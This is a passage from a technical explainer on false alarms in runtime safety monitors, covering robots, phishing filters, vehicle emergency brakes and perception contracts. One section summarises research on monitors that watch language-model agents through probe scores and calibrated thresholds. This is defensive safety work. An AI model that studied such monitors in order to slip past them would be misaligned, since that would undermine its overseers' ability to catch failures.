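A fixed stake is a poor choice on this hill because the monitor typically loses almost all its wealth before the robot reaches the slope. The slope lies between distances 7 and 3, and a healthy robot takes about 600 steps to get there. Every four steps typically include one slip and three forward steps, which together multiply the wealth by 0.92, so after 600 steps about 1/220,000 of it is left. (The expected wealth is still 1, because a few improbable runs end with very large wealth.) If the robot then starts slipping half the time, the monitor typically needs more than 180 steps to raise an alarm. With its initial wealth, it would need about 50.

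Giacobbe and colleagues therefore let the monitor choose each stake from earlier observations, and bet nothing while these show no sign of a violation. The monitor also keeps some money in reserve to open new accounts at regular intervals, so that losses made while the system was healthy delay detection less. If the monitor starts with a total wealth of 1 and fixes each stake before the next observation, the false-alarm bound holds for every such strategy, and a bad one only delays detection.

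A certificate often has several conditions, and the designer can divide δ among them, for example by allotting 0.005 to each of two conditions on averages. Checks that a value stays within its range need no share of δ, because they never raise a false alarm.

The theorem covers only alarms that precede the first violation. If the robot crosses a bad slope and recovers, the monitor keeps the wealth it gained there. A later alarm may then come when nothing is wrong, and δ does not limit how often this happens.

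Kurečka and colleagues extend the method to models that give a range for each probability. A model learned from a finite amount of data is almost never exactly right, so an alarm that reported any departure from it would nearly always be correct but tell the operator nothing. In their example, an agent moves left or right along a row of cells, and the model puts the probability that a move succeeds between 0.65 and 0.85. When the agent tries to move right, the monitor can bet so that a success multiplies its wealth by 1.1 and a failure by 0.4. The expected factor is highest when the success probability is 0.85, and even then it is

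$$0.85 \cdot 1.1 + 0.15 \cdot 0.4 = 0.995$$

so the bet is fair for every probability in the range. If a wind raises the success probability to 0.95, the expected factor becomes 1.065.

For a broad class of such models, Kurečka and colleagues prove that any monitor that meets the false-alarm bound can be replaced by a betting monitor that also meets it and raises its alarm no later than the original.

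Whether the monitor detects a problem still depends on what it bets on. The same wind lowers the success probability of moves to the left to 0.55. If the agent moves left and right equally often, 75 percent of all moves succeed, the middle of the allowed range. A monitor that bets only on the overall success rate will probably never detect the wind. Kurečka and colleagues find this kind of weakness in an earlier monitor, although its statistical guarantee is sound.

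### How long detection takes

Giacobbe and colleagues tested their monitors with δ = 0.05, so an alarm required a wealth of 20. They compared three ways of predicting the next observation: weighting all stored observations equally, favouring recent ones, and favouring those from similar states. The table shows how many of 50 runs raised an alarm after the team made the certificate invalid. The median delay, in observations, is given in brackets where at least half of the runs raised an alarm.

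| System and disturbance | Equal weights | Recent observations | Similar states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heated building, heating 8% weaker | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Heated building, heating 12% weaker | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Two water tanks, extra inflow in 35% of steps | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two water tanks, extra inflow in 45% of steps | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
| Motion controller, 5% weaker | 19 | 12 | 16 |
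| Motion controller, 20% weaker | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

In the building, the certificate fails only in some states and holds on average over the whole run, so a monitor that mixes all states never detects the problem, whereas one that compares similar states always does. The motion controller violates its certificate at every step, yet with the 5 percent weakening every monitor missed the violation in more than half of the runs, because a small violation looks much like chance. Giacobbe and colleagues also prove a limit on the time needed to detect a persistent violation. It grows with the square of 1/ε, where ε is the average score per step that the violation causes, so halving ε quadruples the limit.

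A wait of 700 or 3,000 observations may be acceptable for a heating system, but an emergency brake that takes ten observations a second would need over a minute to collect even 700.

The tests also included 16 pairs of controllers and certificates that other researchers had trained as neural networks. Nobody has verified these certificates for the modified systems used in the tests. An alarm may therefore be correct even in an undisturbed run, so these runs can't be used to measure the false-alarm rate.

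### A barrier monitor on a robot arm

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* uses the same kind of bet for barrier certificates. The bet gains money when B rises and loses money when B falls. Because each run has a fixed maximum length, the designer can let the alarm threshold change over time. A high starting threshold prevents brief early disturbances from raising an alarm, while a low one allows earlier alarms but weakens the guarantee.

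For the system with the certificate x², the paper simulated 1,000 runs of 400 steps from each of 1,000 starting states. The table gives the false-alarm rates for the worst starting state, including the two mentioned earlier:

| Alarm threshold | Proven bound | Bets fixed by the value of B | Bets adapted to recent changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| rises from about 7 to 20 | 13.6% | 11.4% | 3.5% |
| always 20 | 5% | 4.8% | 0.9% |
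| falls from about 1,100 to 20 | 5% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The rate of 4.8 percent shows that the bound of 5 percent cannot be tightened much in general. Each bound applies to a single run, after which the monitor's wealth returns to 1. A robot that carries out 100 tasks a day with a bound of 5 percent per task could have five false alarms a day. The designer can limit the chance of any false alarm over all tasks to 5 percent by dividing the 5 percent among them, but each alarm then requires more evidence.

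The paper also tested the monitor on a simulated robot arm controlled by π0.5, a vision-language-action policy. This kind of neural network turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The three tasks were opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a plate and putting a wine bottle on a rack. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace. The researchers ran each task from ten starting positions, first without a fault and then with six different faults. In runs with a protective stop, an alarm locked the arm.

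| Fault | Runs | Runs with an alarm | Unsafe without the stop | Unsafe with the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| commands rotated by 90° | 30 | 24 | 12 | 2 |
| commands rotated by 137° | 30 | 25 | 15 | 5 |
| commands rotated by 180° | 30 | 25 | 24 | 5 |
| rotated by 90°, small commands ignored | 30 | 24 | 12 | 0 |
| constant push of 10 newtons | 30 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| constant push of 25 newtons | 30 | 24 | 20 | 7 |

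The stop reduced unsafe runs from 83 to 19. In some of those 19, the arm left the workspace in 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence.

Whether an alarm counts as false depends on the reference standard. With a push of 10 newtons, the monitor raised an alarm in 15 runs, but the arm never left the workspace. All 15 alarms were false if the standard is actual danger, but they may all have been correct if the standard is the certificate. Stopping the arm at these alarms reduced the number of runs in which it completed the task from 12 of 30 to 10.

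The theorem offers little protection against false alarms in this test. The researchers chose a threshold that starts low because they considered a missed exit a serious error. With their settings, the proven upper bound on the false-alarm probability is about 27 percent per run. This bound applies only if the certificate is valid for the healthy arm. The certificate for each task is a neural network that the researchers trained on 20 fault-free runs and never verified. If it is invalid, the theorem does not limit how often the monitor raises an alarm on a healthy arm.

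### Calibrating a threshold on harmless cases

Many monitors have no certificate to test. They compute a score, such as how suspicious an e-mail looks, and raise an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. Conformal calibration sets this threshold using recorded cases in which an alarm would be false.

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, apply it to language models that screen e-mails for phishing and spam. The reference standard is the label of the e-mail, so an alarm is false if the e-mail is legitimate. Let s₁ to sₙ be the scores of n legitimate e-mails that played no part in building the classifier. A new e-mail with score s gets the value

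$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of } s_i \ge s}{n+1}$$

and the monitor raises an alarm if p is at most α. Take 99 recorded e-mails and α = 0.05. The alarm sounds if at most four of them have a score as high as the new one, which puts the new e-mail among the top five of 100. If it is legitimate and comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to have any rank, so this happens with probability at most 5 percent.

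The argument requires exchangeability, which means that every order of the 100 legitimate e-mails is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this condition. The argument requires no knowledge of how the classifier works or how its scores are distributed.

With 99 recorded e-mails, the smallest possible p is 1/100, so the monitor never raises an alarm if the designer sets α below that. To be able to raise an alarm at an α of one in a million, the monitor needs almost a million recorded e-mails, and at α = 0 no number is enough.

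The 5 percent is also an average over all the sets of e-mails that the designer might have collected. Some sets contain few high scores by chance, which makes the threshold too low. With 99 independent e-mails and no tied scores, roughly one set in ten gives a true false-alarm rate above 8 percent. A larger set makes such errors smaller.

Conformal calibration bounds false alarms only, so the monitor may still miss most phishing e-mails. Bista and colleagues compared it with the common practice of choosing a threshold that gives the desired false-alarm rate on a validation set. They aimed for a rate of 1 percent and calibrated on 2,000 legitimate e-mails:

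| Classifier | Ordinary threshold: false alarms | Ordinary threshold: detected | Conformal threshold: false alarms | Conformal threshold: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on e-mails | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o gave only 11 and 10 different scores, such as 0.9 and 0.95, so many e-mails shared each score and no threshold could separate them. For GPT-4o, one threshold gave 1.5 percent false alarms, which was too many, and the next threshold up missed almost half of the unwanted e-mails. Detection improved when the team made the scores finer by letting GPT-4o answer with some randomness and averaging three answers. The conformal threshold then detected 73.2 percent of unwanted e-mails with 0.5 percent false alarms, compared with 28.5 percent detected using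 a single random answer.

### When the data changes

Suppose a company changes its newsletter and the new version looks slightly more like phishing. Legitimate e-mails are then no longer exchangeable with the recorded ones, and more of them may trigger the alarm. Bista and colleagues state that the false-alarm probability is at most α + ε, where ε is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of legitimate e-mails. Kiefer and Sistla use the same measure to compare healthy and faulty systems. With α = 1 percent and ε = 5 percent, the bound is 6 percent. In practice nobody knows ε, so the formula shows how the guarantee weakens but rarely gives a number that an engineer can rely on.

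A change in the phishing e-mails does not affect the false-alarm bound, because the calibration uses only legitimate e-mails. A new kind of phishing can get past the monitor, but it can't cause more false alarms.

The recorded e-mails may also be unrepresentative from the start. Bista and colleagues point out that an e-mail becomes "confirmed legitimate" because the filter let it through, an analyst checked it or a customer vouched for it, and each route favours certain kinds of e-mail. They try to correct for this by matching the mix of e-mails in the two sets, and they recommend recalibrating after every change to the classifier.

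The hill robot's monitor depends on different assumptions. It needs no recorded examples, and the robot's behaviour can change from step to step as long as its average progress stays high enough. But someone has to state exactly what a healthy system does on average, which is hard for e-mails.

### Monitors for language models

The same calibration can work for a classifier that monitors a language model, given enough harmless behaviour to calibrate on. Researchers have begun to study such bounds, though much of the work concerns how well the monitors perform in practice.

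*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) examines classifiers that read the internal values of language models working as agents on multi-step tasks. It cites an earlier system, PrefixGuard, which reliably ranked dangerous runs above harmless ones but did not always give usable first alerts at a low false-alarm rate. Good ranking averaged over all thresholds is weak evidence of how a monitor performs at the strict thresholds needed to keep false alarms rare.

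An agent's monitor computes a score at every step, so it needs a false-alarm bound for the whole task. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) provides one for robot policies by calibrating on whole runs. The method records the highest score in each successful run and uses these to set a threshold. If a new successful run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, the probability that its score ever exceeds the threshold is at most α. With recordings of failed runs, the method can also test whether a threshold detects a required share of failures in time.

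Operators often replace the model behind a service, and *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) notes that a threshold calibrated for one model gives no guarantee for the next. The paper studies services in which a language model answers questions from retrieved documents. It combines calibration with a betting monitor that keeps running whenever the model changes. The permitted false-alarm probability is split between errors in calibration and misleading evidence during operation. The paper also warns against monitors that only test whether the scores have changed, because they can raise an alarm even when the service misses no more answers than before.

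A betting bound can also limit the opposite error, a false all-clear. The hill robot's monitor bets against "the robot is healthy", so its bound limits false alarms. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) bets against "the model is unsafe at this setting" and certifies the setting as safe after a large gain. Its theorem bounds the probability of certifying an unsafe setting, but not how often the method withholds approval from a safe one.

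### What a clean test shows

Without a certificate or a calibrated score, an engineer can still run the monitor on harmless cases and count the alarms. With none in n independent trials, the rule of roughly 3/n from earlier gives a 95 percent upper bound on the false-alarm rate. The exact bound is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

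| Trials without a false alarm | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

The bound never reaches zero, and a single false alarm raises it to about 4.7/n, or 1.6 percent for 300 trials.

The first row fits the robot arm, which raised no alarm in 30 fault-free runs. If we treat those runs as independent samples of the arm's normal work, its false-alarm rate is below 9.5 percent with 95 percent confidence. This bound is tighter than the theorem's 27 percent, and it holds whether or not the certificate is valid. But it applies only to these three tasks in this simulator, in their usual proportions, whereas the theorem would apply wherever the certificate is valid.

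The trials must also be independent of the design. Suppose an engineer tests a monitor on 300 cases, changes it whenever it raises a false alarm, and starts again with 300 new cases. A monitor with a true false alarm rate of 1 percent has only a 5 percent chance of passing. If the changes don't affect that rate, the chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is 63 percent. The engineer can avoid this error by testing the final version on new cases and reporting that result, whatever it is.

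## Why is the guarantee hard to extend to learned perception?

A self-driving car has to recognise pedestrians in camera images. Nobody knows how to write a conventional program that does this reliably, so engineers train a neural network on examples. Most of the proofs about vehicles in earlier sections start from the output of perception and assume, for instance, that a measured distance is correct to within 2 m. Extending the guarantee to the camera would require a proof that covers the network's output for every image the car might record.

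### Pedestrians have no definition in pixels

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) contrasts two machines. The first is a factory robot that must not collide with a human. Its engineers can turn this goal into a rule about sensor readings by comparing the robot's braking distance with the distance to any obstacle its laser detects. The monitor has both distances, so the rule can serve as a reference standard.

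One example is a car whose emergency brake should stop for pedestrians but only slow down slightly for moving vehicles. A laser can't tell the two apart, and a car that stopped for both would brake far too often. A camera image usually contains enough information to distinguish them, but nobody can state which combinations of pixel values show a pedestrian. A life-size photograph of a person on the side of a bus may produce almost the same pixels as a real person standing there. A prover therefore has no formal definition of "pedestrian" to use in proving that every alarm implies a pedestrian.

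Statistics can partly get around this problem. Bensalem and colleagues define a network's error rate as

$$\sum_x O(x)\cdot[N(x)\neq f(x)]$$

where O(x) is the probability that image x occurs in use, N(x) is the network's answer and f(x) is the correct one. The bracket is 1 if the answers differ and 0 otherwise. The function f is the missing definition. People who label images supply its value for one image at a time, which is enough to estimate the sum but not to prove that it is zero. They may also label the same image differently, and then no network can agree with all of them.

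The best reply is to define the condition in terms of the physical world. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, point out that safety requirements concern objects and their positions, not pixels. "A person is in the lane less than 25 m ahead" is precise enough for a proof about braking. But the proof takes the person's position as given and doesn't show that the system infers it correctly from the image.

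### Faint noise, rain and a moved camera

Cheng's lemma replaces the missing definition with closeness to a training image, meaning that no value differs by more than Δ. If the designer applies Δ to pixels on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a Δ of 0.01 covers faint sensor noise.

Suppose a camera facing a zebra crossing moves sideways by the width of one pixel. The two images look identical to a person, but pixels along the edges of the stripes change from black to white, a difference of 1. A Δ of 1 would cover this movement, but it would also cover every other possible image, so the monitor would never raise an alarm.

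A designer can do better by describing the change through its cause. Take the earlier example of a neuron that computes max(0, 2x − y), with the training inputs (1, 1) and (2, 1). If brighter light adds the same amount c to both inputs, the neuron's value becomes

$$2(x+c)-(y+c) = (2x-y)+c$$

so it changes by only c. A change in brightness of up to 0.3 therefore keeps the values between 0.7 and 1.3 for the first training input and between 2.7 and 3.3 for the second. These are exactly the ranges that the monitor needed to cover independent changes of 0.1. Without accepting any more values, it tolerates a brightness change three times as large. The calculation has to treat c as one shared quantity, because interval propagation with two independent inputs would give much wider ranges.

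This method also suits a rotation or a change of contrast, where a formula gives the new value of each pixel. Rain is harder because it leaves streaks and drops on the lens, dims the scene and makes the road reflect headlights. A designer can add simulated rain to the training images and prove something about those, but to apply the proof to real rain, the designer also has to assume that it looks like the simulation. A new viewpoint is harder still, since nearby objects move further across the image than distant ones and uncover things the original image doesn't show.

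Ferreira and colleagues describe two practical remedies: removing the disturbance from the image before the network processes it, or switching to a backup sensor. Both may reduce false alarms in bad weather, but neither comes with a proof that the cleaned image is close to a training image.

### Large networks

Some properties can be written down precisely, such as "no small change to this image alters the network's decision", but are hard to check because of the amount of computation required. A ReLU neuron is either on or off, and once the state of every neuron is fixed, the network is a linear function that a computer can check easily. But each neuron whose state depends on the exact input can double the number of cases. With 300 such neurons, there can be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

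Precise verification tools rule out many cases early, but their worst-case running time is still exponential. Interval propagation doesn't split the problem into cases and takes only about twice as many multiplications as running the network, but its bounds are loose.

In 2023, Bensalem and colleagues wrote that methods for checking small changes could handle either a limited number of neurons or a limited number of varying inputs. They noted that verification is already difficult for conventional programs of several thousand lines, while modern networks typically have millions or billions of neurons. In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues still described the scaling problems as severe for foundation models, the large general-purpose networks that increasingly interpret scenes and plan actions for vehicles and robots.

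One can also leave the network out of the proof. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues did this in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline on the ocean floor. A network estimates the distance and direction to the pipeline from sonar images. The network was too complex for their verification model, so they assumed that its estimates are always correct to within a fixed error. The network's size then doesn't affect the proof, but someone has to justify the assumption.

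### Roads that the training data leave out

Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a network trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street images with a fixed list of object types. The list has no entry for dogs, so when a dog crosses the road, the network can't give a correct answer and an alarm is justified.

They also mention a pedestrian detector that was trained in summer and encounters people in winter coats. Winter is well within the operational design domain, but the images are unfamiliar, and an alarm about them is needless if the network still recognises the people. The network can also be wrong about familiar images. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the best network in their survey misclassified about 9 percent of the test images, even though these came from the same source as the training data. Ferreira and colleagues therefore want to judge monitors by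 whether they detect the network's wrong answers.

Collecting more data helps, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions, such as the weather, the road surface and the position of the sun, with five possible values each, give almost 10 million combinations. A training set may contain every value of every condition and still miss most of the combinations.

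Carmakers can reduce the problem by narrowing the operational design domain. BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road works only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the safety case behind it and their plans for gaps that appear after release, such as temporarily deactivating the system on certain stretches of road. Even so, they write that no current perception system can meet a requirement such as "detect every pedestrian within 50 m" with "probability 1", and that one can never be certain about a new combination of conditions.

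### Perception contracts

In software engineering, a contract is a commitment that a program's output will stay within a specified range for a given input. A perception contract applies this idea to a network that interprets sensor data. An article from *Quanta*'s Abstractions blog, republished by the science magazine Nautilus, describes how Sayan Mitra, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues use such contracts to prove that vehicles are safe:

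1. They start from a vehicle that would be safe if it perceived its surroundings perfectly.
2. They determine a range for the error that the perception system introduces.
3. They prove that the vehicle stays safe as long as the error stays within that range.
4. They test statistically whether, and how often, a given network meets the bound.

The article compares this to driving with an inaccurate speedometer. A driver who knows the reading is never off by more than 5 mph can avoid speeding by keeping the needle 5 mph below the limit.

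Mitra's team has used this method to prove the safety of lane tracking for cars and landing systems for autonomous aircraft. The aerospace company Sierra Nevada has tested the method for landing a drone on an aircraft carrier. In simulations at Boeing, aircraft lined up better with the runway, and the company planned to try the method on an experimental plane.

Mitra's proofs concern safety, but a contract can also rule out false alarms. Suppose a camera network estimates the distance to an obstacle, and its contract guarantees that the estimate is within 2 m of the true distance. The certain-danger rule from the braking example, which brakes only at readings below 23 m, then never brakes while the driver could still stop. The contract also has to guarantee that the network never reports an obstacle that isn't there, because the error bound doesn't apply without a true distance. For the free-space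 exchange between a commander and a checker, a contract could limit how much the two free spaces differ.

Steps 1 to 3 can be proved mathematically. Step 4 usually can't, for the reasons given above, so engineers estimate the error from data. If they compare the network's estimates with accurately measured distances in 3,000 independent images and find no error above 2 m, the 3/n rule puts the rate of such errors below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. At ten images a second, that allows one error above 2 m every 100 seconds on average. Few of these would cause false braking, since the error also has to push the estimate of a safe distance below 23 m. But to support a 95 percent chance of no error above 2 m in an hour of driving, the engineers would need about 2.1 million independent images with no such error. In the article about Mitra's work, Dragos Margineantu of Boeing says determining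 the uncertainty in the estimates is one of the biggest challenges.

Many published guarantees don't state such conditions clearly. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, reviewed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on cyber-physical systems, which are machines controlled by software, such as cars and drones. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, and describe the connection between them as an implication:

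$$(\text{the model has the property}) \wedge (\text{the assumptions hold}) \Rightarrow (\text{the real system has the property})$$

Li and colleagues found that papers often leave assumptions about sensing and perception underspecified, and rarely state assumptions about neural networks explicitly. An assumption counted only if observations could contradict it. "The data in operation follow the same distribution as the training data" counts because a statistical test can reveal a change, but "the environment behaves reasonably" is too vague to test. Li and colleagues ask researchers to describe and test their perception assumptions. If a paper leaves out its assumption about the camera, people who use the result can't check whether that assumption holds on their own roads.

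### Monitoring the assumptions

An assumption that held in tests may fail later, when the water is murkier or the light is lower. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore propose to monitor the assumptions while the system runs. For the underwater vehicle they list six, and explain that some of them matter only in certain situations:

| Assumption | Matters if the vehicle reports an obstacle | Matters if it reports none |
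|---|---|---|
| The vehicle's state is one that the proof covers | yes | yes |
| The vehicle moves as the model predicts | yes | yes |
| Errors in the distance and direction to the pipeline are bounded | yes | yes |
| The error in the distance to the obstacle is bounded | yes | no |
| The detector invents no obstacles | yes | no |
| The detector overlooks no obstacles | no | yes |

(The table follows their explanation. The formula they print seems to swap the last two assumptions, and a monitor built from it would ignore invented obstacles exactly when the vehicle reacts to one.)

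Such a monitor can raise false alarms of its own, for two reasons. The first is that a violated assumption does not always mean danger. If the contract allows an error of 2 m and the network places an obstacle at 206 m instead of 200 m, the contract is broken but the car is safe. The alarm correctly reports the violated assumption but is false as a warning of danger, like the ModelPlex alarm about a little evaporated water.

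The other reason is that the monitor has no access to the true distance, so it can only estimate the probability that an assumption holds, for instance from the network's confidence. Suppose it estimates a 99 percent probability for each of the five assumptions that matter when the vehicle reports an obstacle. If violations are independent, the probability that all five hold is about 95 percent. If violations always occur together, because murky water spoils every sonar reading at once, the probability is 99 percent. A monitor that requires at least 96 percent would raise an alarm in the first case but not in the second. For this reason, Ruchkin and colleagues warn against simply multiplying the probabilities. Their paper sets out a plan and reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how often these alarms would occur.

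Designers can avoid some false alarms by making the contract no stricter than safety requires. An error of 20 m may be acceptable at 200 m but not at 25 m. Zheng and colleagues recommend error bounds that depend on the situation, and they want perception components to report "unknown" when they can't meet their contract. The car can then respond to a doubtful reading by slowing gently instead of braking hard.

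### Judging false braking from recordings

After an emergency brake acts on a real road, someone has to decide whether it should have. Betschinske and Peters (2025), in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, find three definitions of a necessary intervention in earlier work: one that the driver would want, one that responds to a sufficiently critical situation, or one without which a collision would have occurred. Engineers often leave the decision to people who watch the recordings, who may approve of braking for an obstacle that doesn't exist because the scene looks dangerous for some other reason.

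Betschinske and Peters propose a fixed rule based on the third definition. A program compares the other road user's recorded path with a hypothetical path for the car. In the hypothetical path, the car follows its actual route but keeps the acceleration it had when the brake acted, as if the driver had noticed nothing. The braking counts as justified if the two would have collided, and as false otherwise. It also counts as false if the recording itself shows the two overlapping, which usually points to a measurement error.

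The rule was tested using drone recordings of real traffic and a simple simulated brake. After incomplete and doubtful recordings were removed, 204 braking events remained. The rule classified 36 as justified and 168 as false. This split reflects how simple the brake was and can't be taken as a rate for real cars. Three people with a background in automotive engineering also judged each event, and all three gave the same overall answer in only 73 percent of cases. Before they saw the rule's verdicts, their answers were on average closer to those verdicts than to each other's, except for one person, who often chose neutral or hesitant answers.

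The remaining disagreements show where the rule is debatable. In 18 of the events it classified as justified, the driver could have prevented the collision by accelerating slightly less or braking very lightly. In 15 of the events it classified as false, the car passed close to a pedestrian, cyclist or other road user without touching them, and at least one person was unsure about the verdict or disagreed with it. Betschinske and Peters recommend using the rule to check human judges for consistency, but not yet to replace them.

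Real vehicles raise further problems. For their master's thesis, *Analysis of AEB False Positives in Urban Bus Operations*, Gong and Wang (2026) examined 3,160 recordings from 20 London buses. The emergency brake ran in shadow mode, so they could see when it would have intervened, but it did not control the bus. They found 123 braking events. Following a Transport for London specification, they classified an event as false if at least 1.4 seconds remained before a collision (more at higher speeds) or if the driver did not brake within 1.2 seconds.

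By this definition 63 events were false, or 51 percent. But in 60 of the 123 events the radar had no obstacle ahead, and 43 of those counted as correct because the driver happened to brake. A bus driver may brake for a stop or a traffic light, so this is weak evidence of danger. The result depends heavily on the definition:

| An event is false if ... | False events | Share of 123 |
|---|---|---|
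| too much time remained | 42 | 34% |
| too much time remained or the driver did not brake | 63 | 51% |
| either of these applies or the radar had no obstacle | 106 | 86% |

The figure in the last row may be too high, since the camera could have detected something that the radar missed. Only one event had video, and that event was counted as correct, so nobody has confirmed any of the false events by eye. One bus accounted for 27 of the 63, which may point to a problem with its sensors, software or route.

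Regulators avoid these disputes by choosing the situation in advance. In the US rule's two false-activation tests, with the steel plate and the parked cars, everyone knows there is nothing to hit. The tests are easy to repeat, but they don't bind large carmakers yet, and they cover very few of the scenes in which a camera network could make a mistake.

### How many kilometres a low rate takes

The drone data in Betschinske and Peters's study include 35,961 km of motorway driving, during which their simple brake never intervened. By the 3/n rule, this supports a rate below one intervention per 12,000 km at 95 percent confidence, if the kilometres are independent and representative. To support a rate below one false braking per million kilometres, an engineer would need 3 million kilometres without any, or about 4.7 million if one occurred.

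The numbers are much larger for injuries. In an invented example, Werling and colleagues assume that human drivers cause 1.5 severe or fatal injuries per 10 million hours. Showing that a car stays below this rate would take 20 million hours of driving without such an injury, or almost 23 years for 100 cars driving day and night. Werling and colleagues call trying to prove safety by road tests alone the "Approval Trap".

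They escape it by testing components separately. In their example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. The estimated failure probabilities are p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002 and p₃ = 3/1002, where the additions allow for the limited data. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

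$$p_1p_2+p_1p_3+p_2p_3-2p_1p_2p_3 \approx 1.1\times 10^{-5}$$

Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 encounters, 100 times as many. The formula also applies to false alarms, where p is the probability that a sensor reports an obstacle that isn't there.

The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose that in one encounter out of 10,000, low sun and a wet road fool two sensors at once. The true failure probability is at least nine times the estimate that assumes independence, yet 1,000 encounters have a 90 percent chance of including no such failure. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis, and their full method models how conditions such as the weather affect several components together.

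### Statistical claims and proofs about the rest of the system

Bensalem and colleagues conclude that learned components allow only statistical guarantees. Engineers can aim to write conventional software without faults, but failures in neural networks are so easy to find that a perfect network for a real task seems unlikely. Bensalem and colleagues want to establish the network's error rates and then calculate how they affect the whole system. BMW's safety case takes a similar approach and supported the regulatory approval of a car that people can buy.

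Zheng and colleagues put more weight on proofs about everything around the network. They recommend stating the perception assumptions as contracts, verifying the components that rely on them, and handing control to a simpler, verified controller when a monitor detects a violation. (Ruchkin is also an author of the review and the underwater study, so the three papers are not independent support for this view.)

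The two positions are compatible, because both accept that claims about the network itself will be statistical. Suppose engineers have proved that an emergency brake raises no false alarms while its perception contract holds. A false alarm can then occur only if the contract is violated, so

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{false alarm}) \le \mathbb{P}(\text{contract violated})$$

If the contract fails in at most one drive in 1,000, the brake raises a false alarm in at most one drive in 1,000. The proof therefore lets engineers bound the false-alarm rate by measuring perception errors. This is useful because they can measure those errors in every image, whereas false braking is rare. They can also change the braking rule and repeat the proof without new road tests, as long as the change doesn't lead the car into situations where its perception is worse.

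A monitor for the contract makes the system safer when perception fails, but if it can also trigger the emergency brake, its false alarms add to the system's total. If it raises a false alarm in at most five drives in 1,000, the limit for the whole system rises from one drive in 1,000 to six. If the designer only lets this monitor slow the car, the limit for emergency braking stays at one drive in 1,000, but the car will sometimes slow down without cause.
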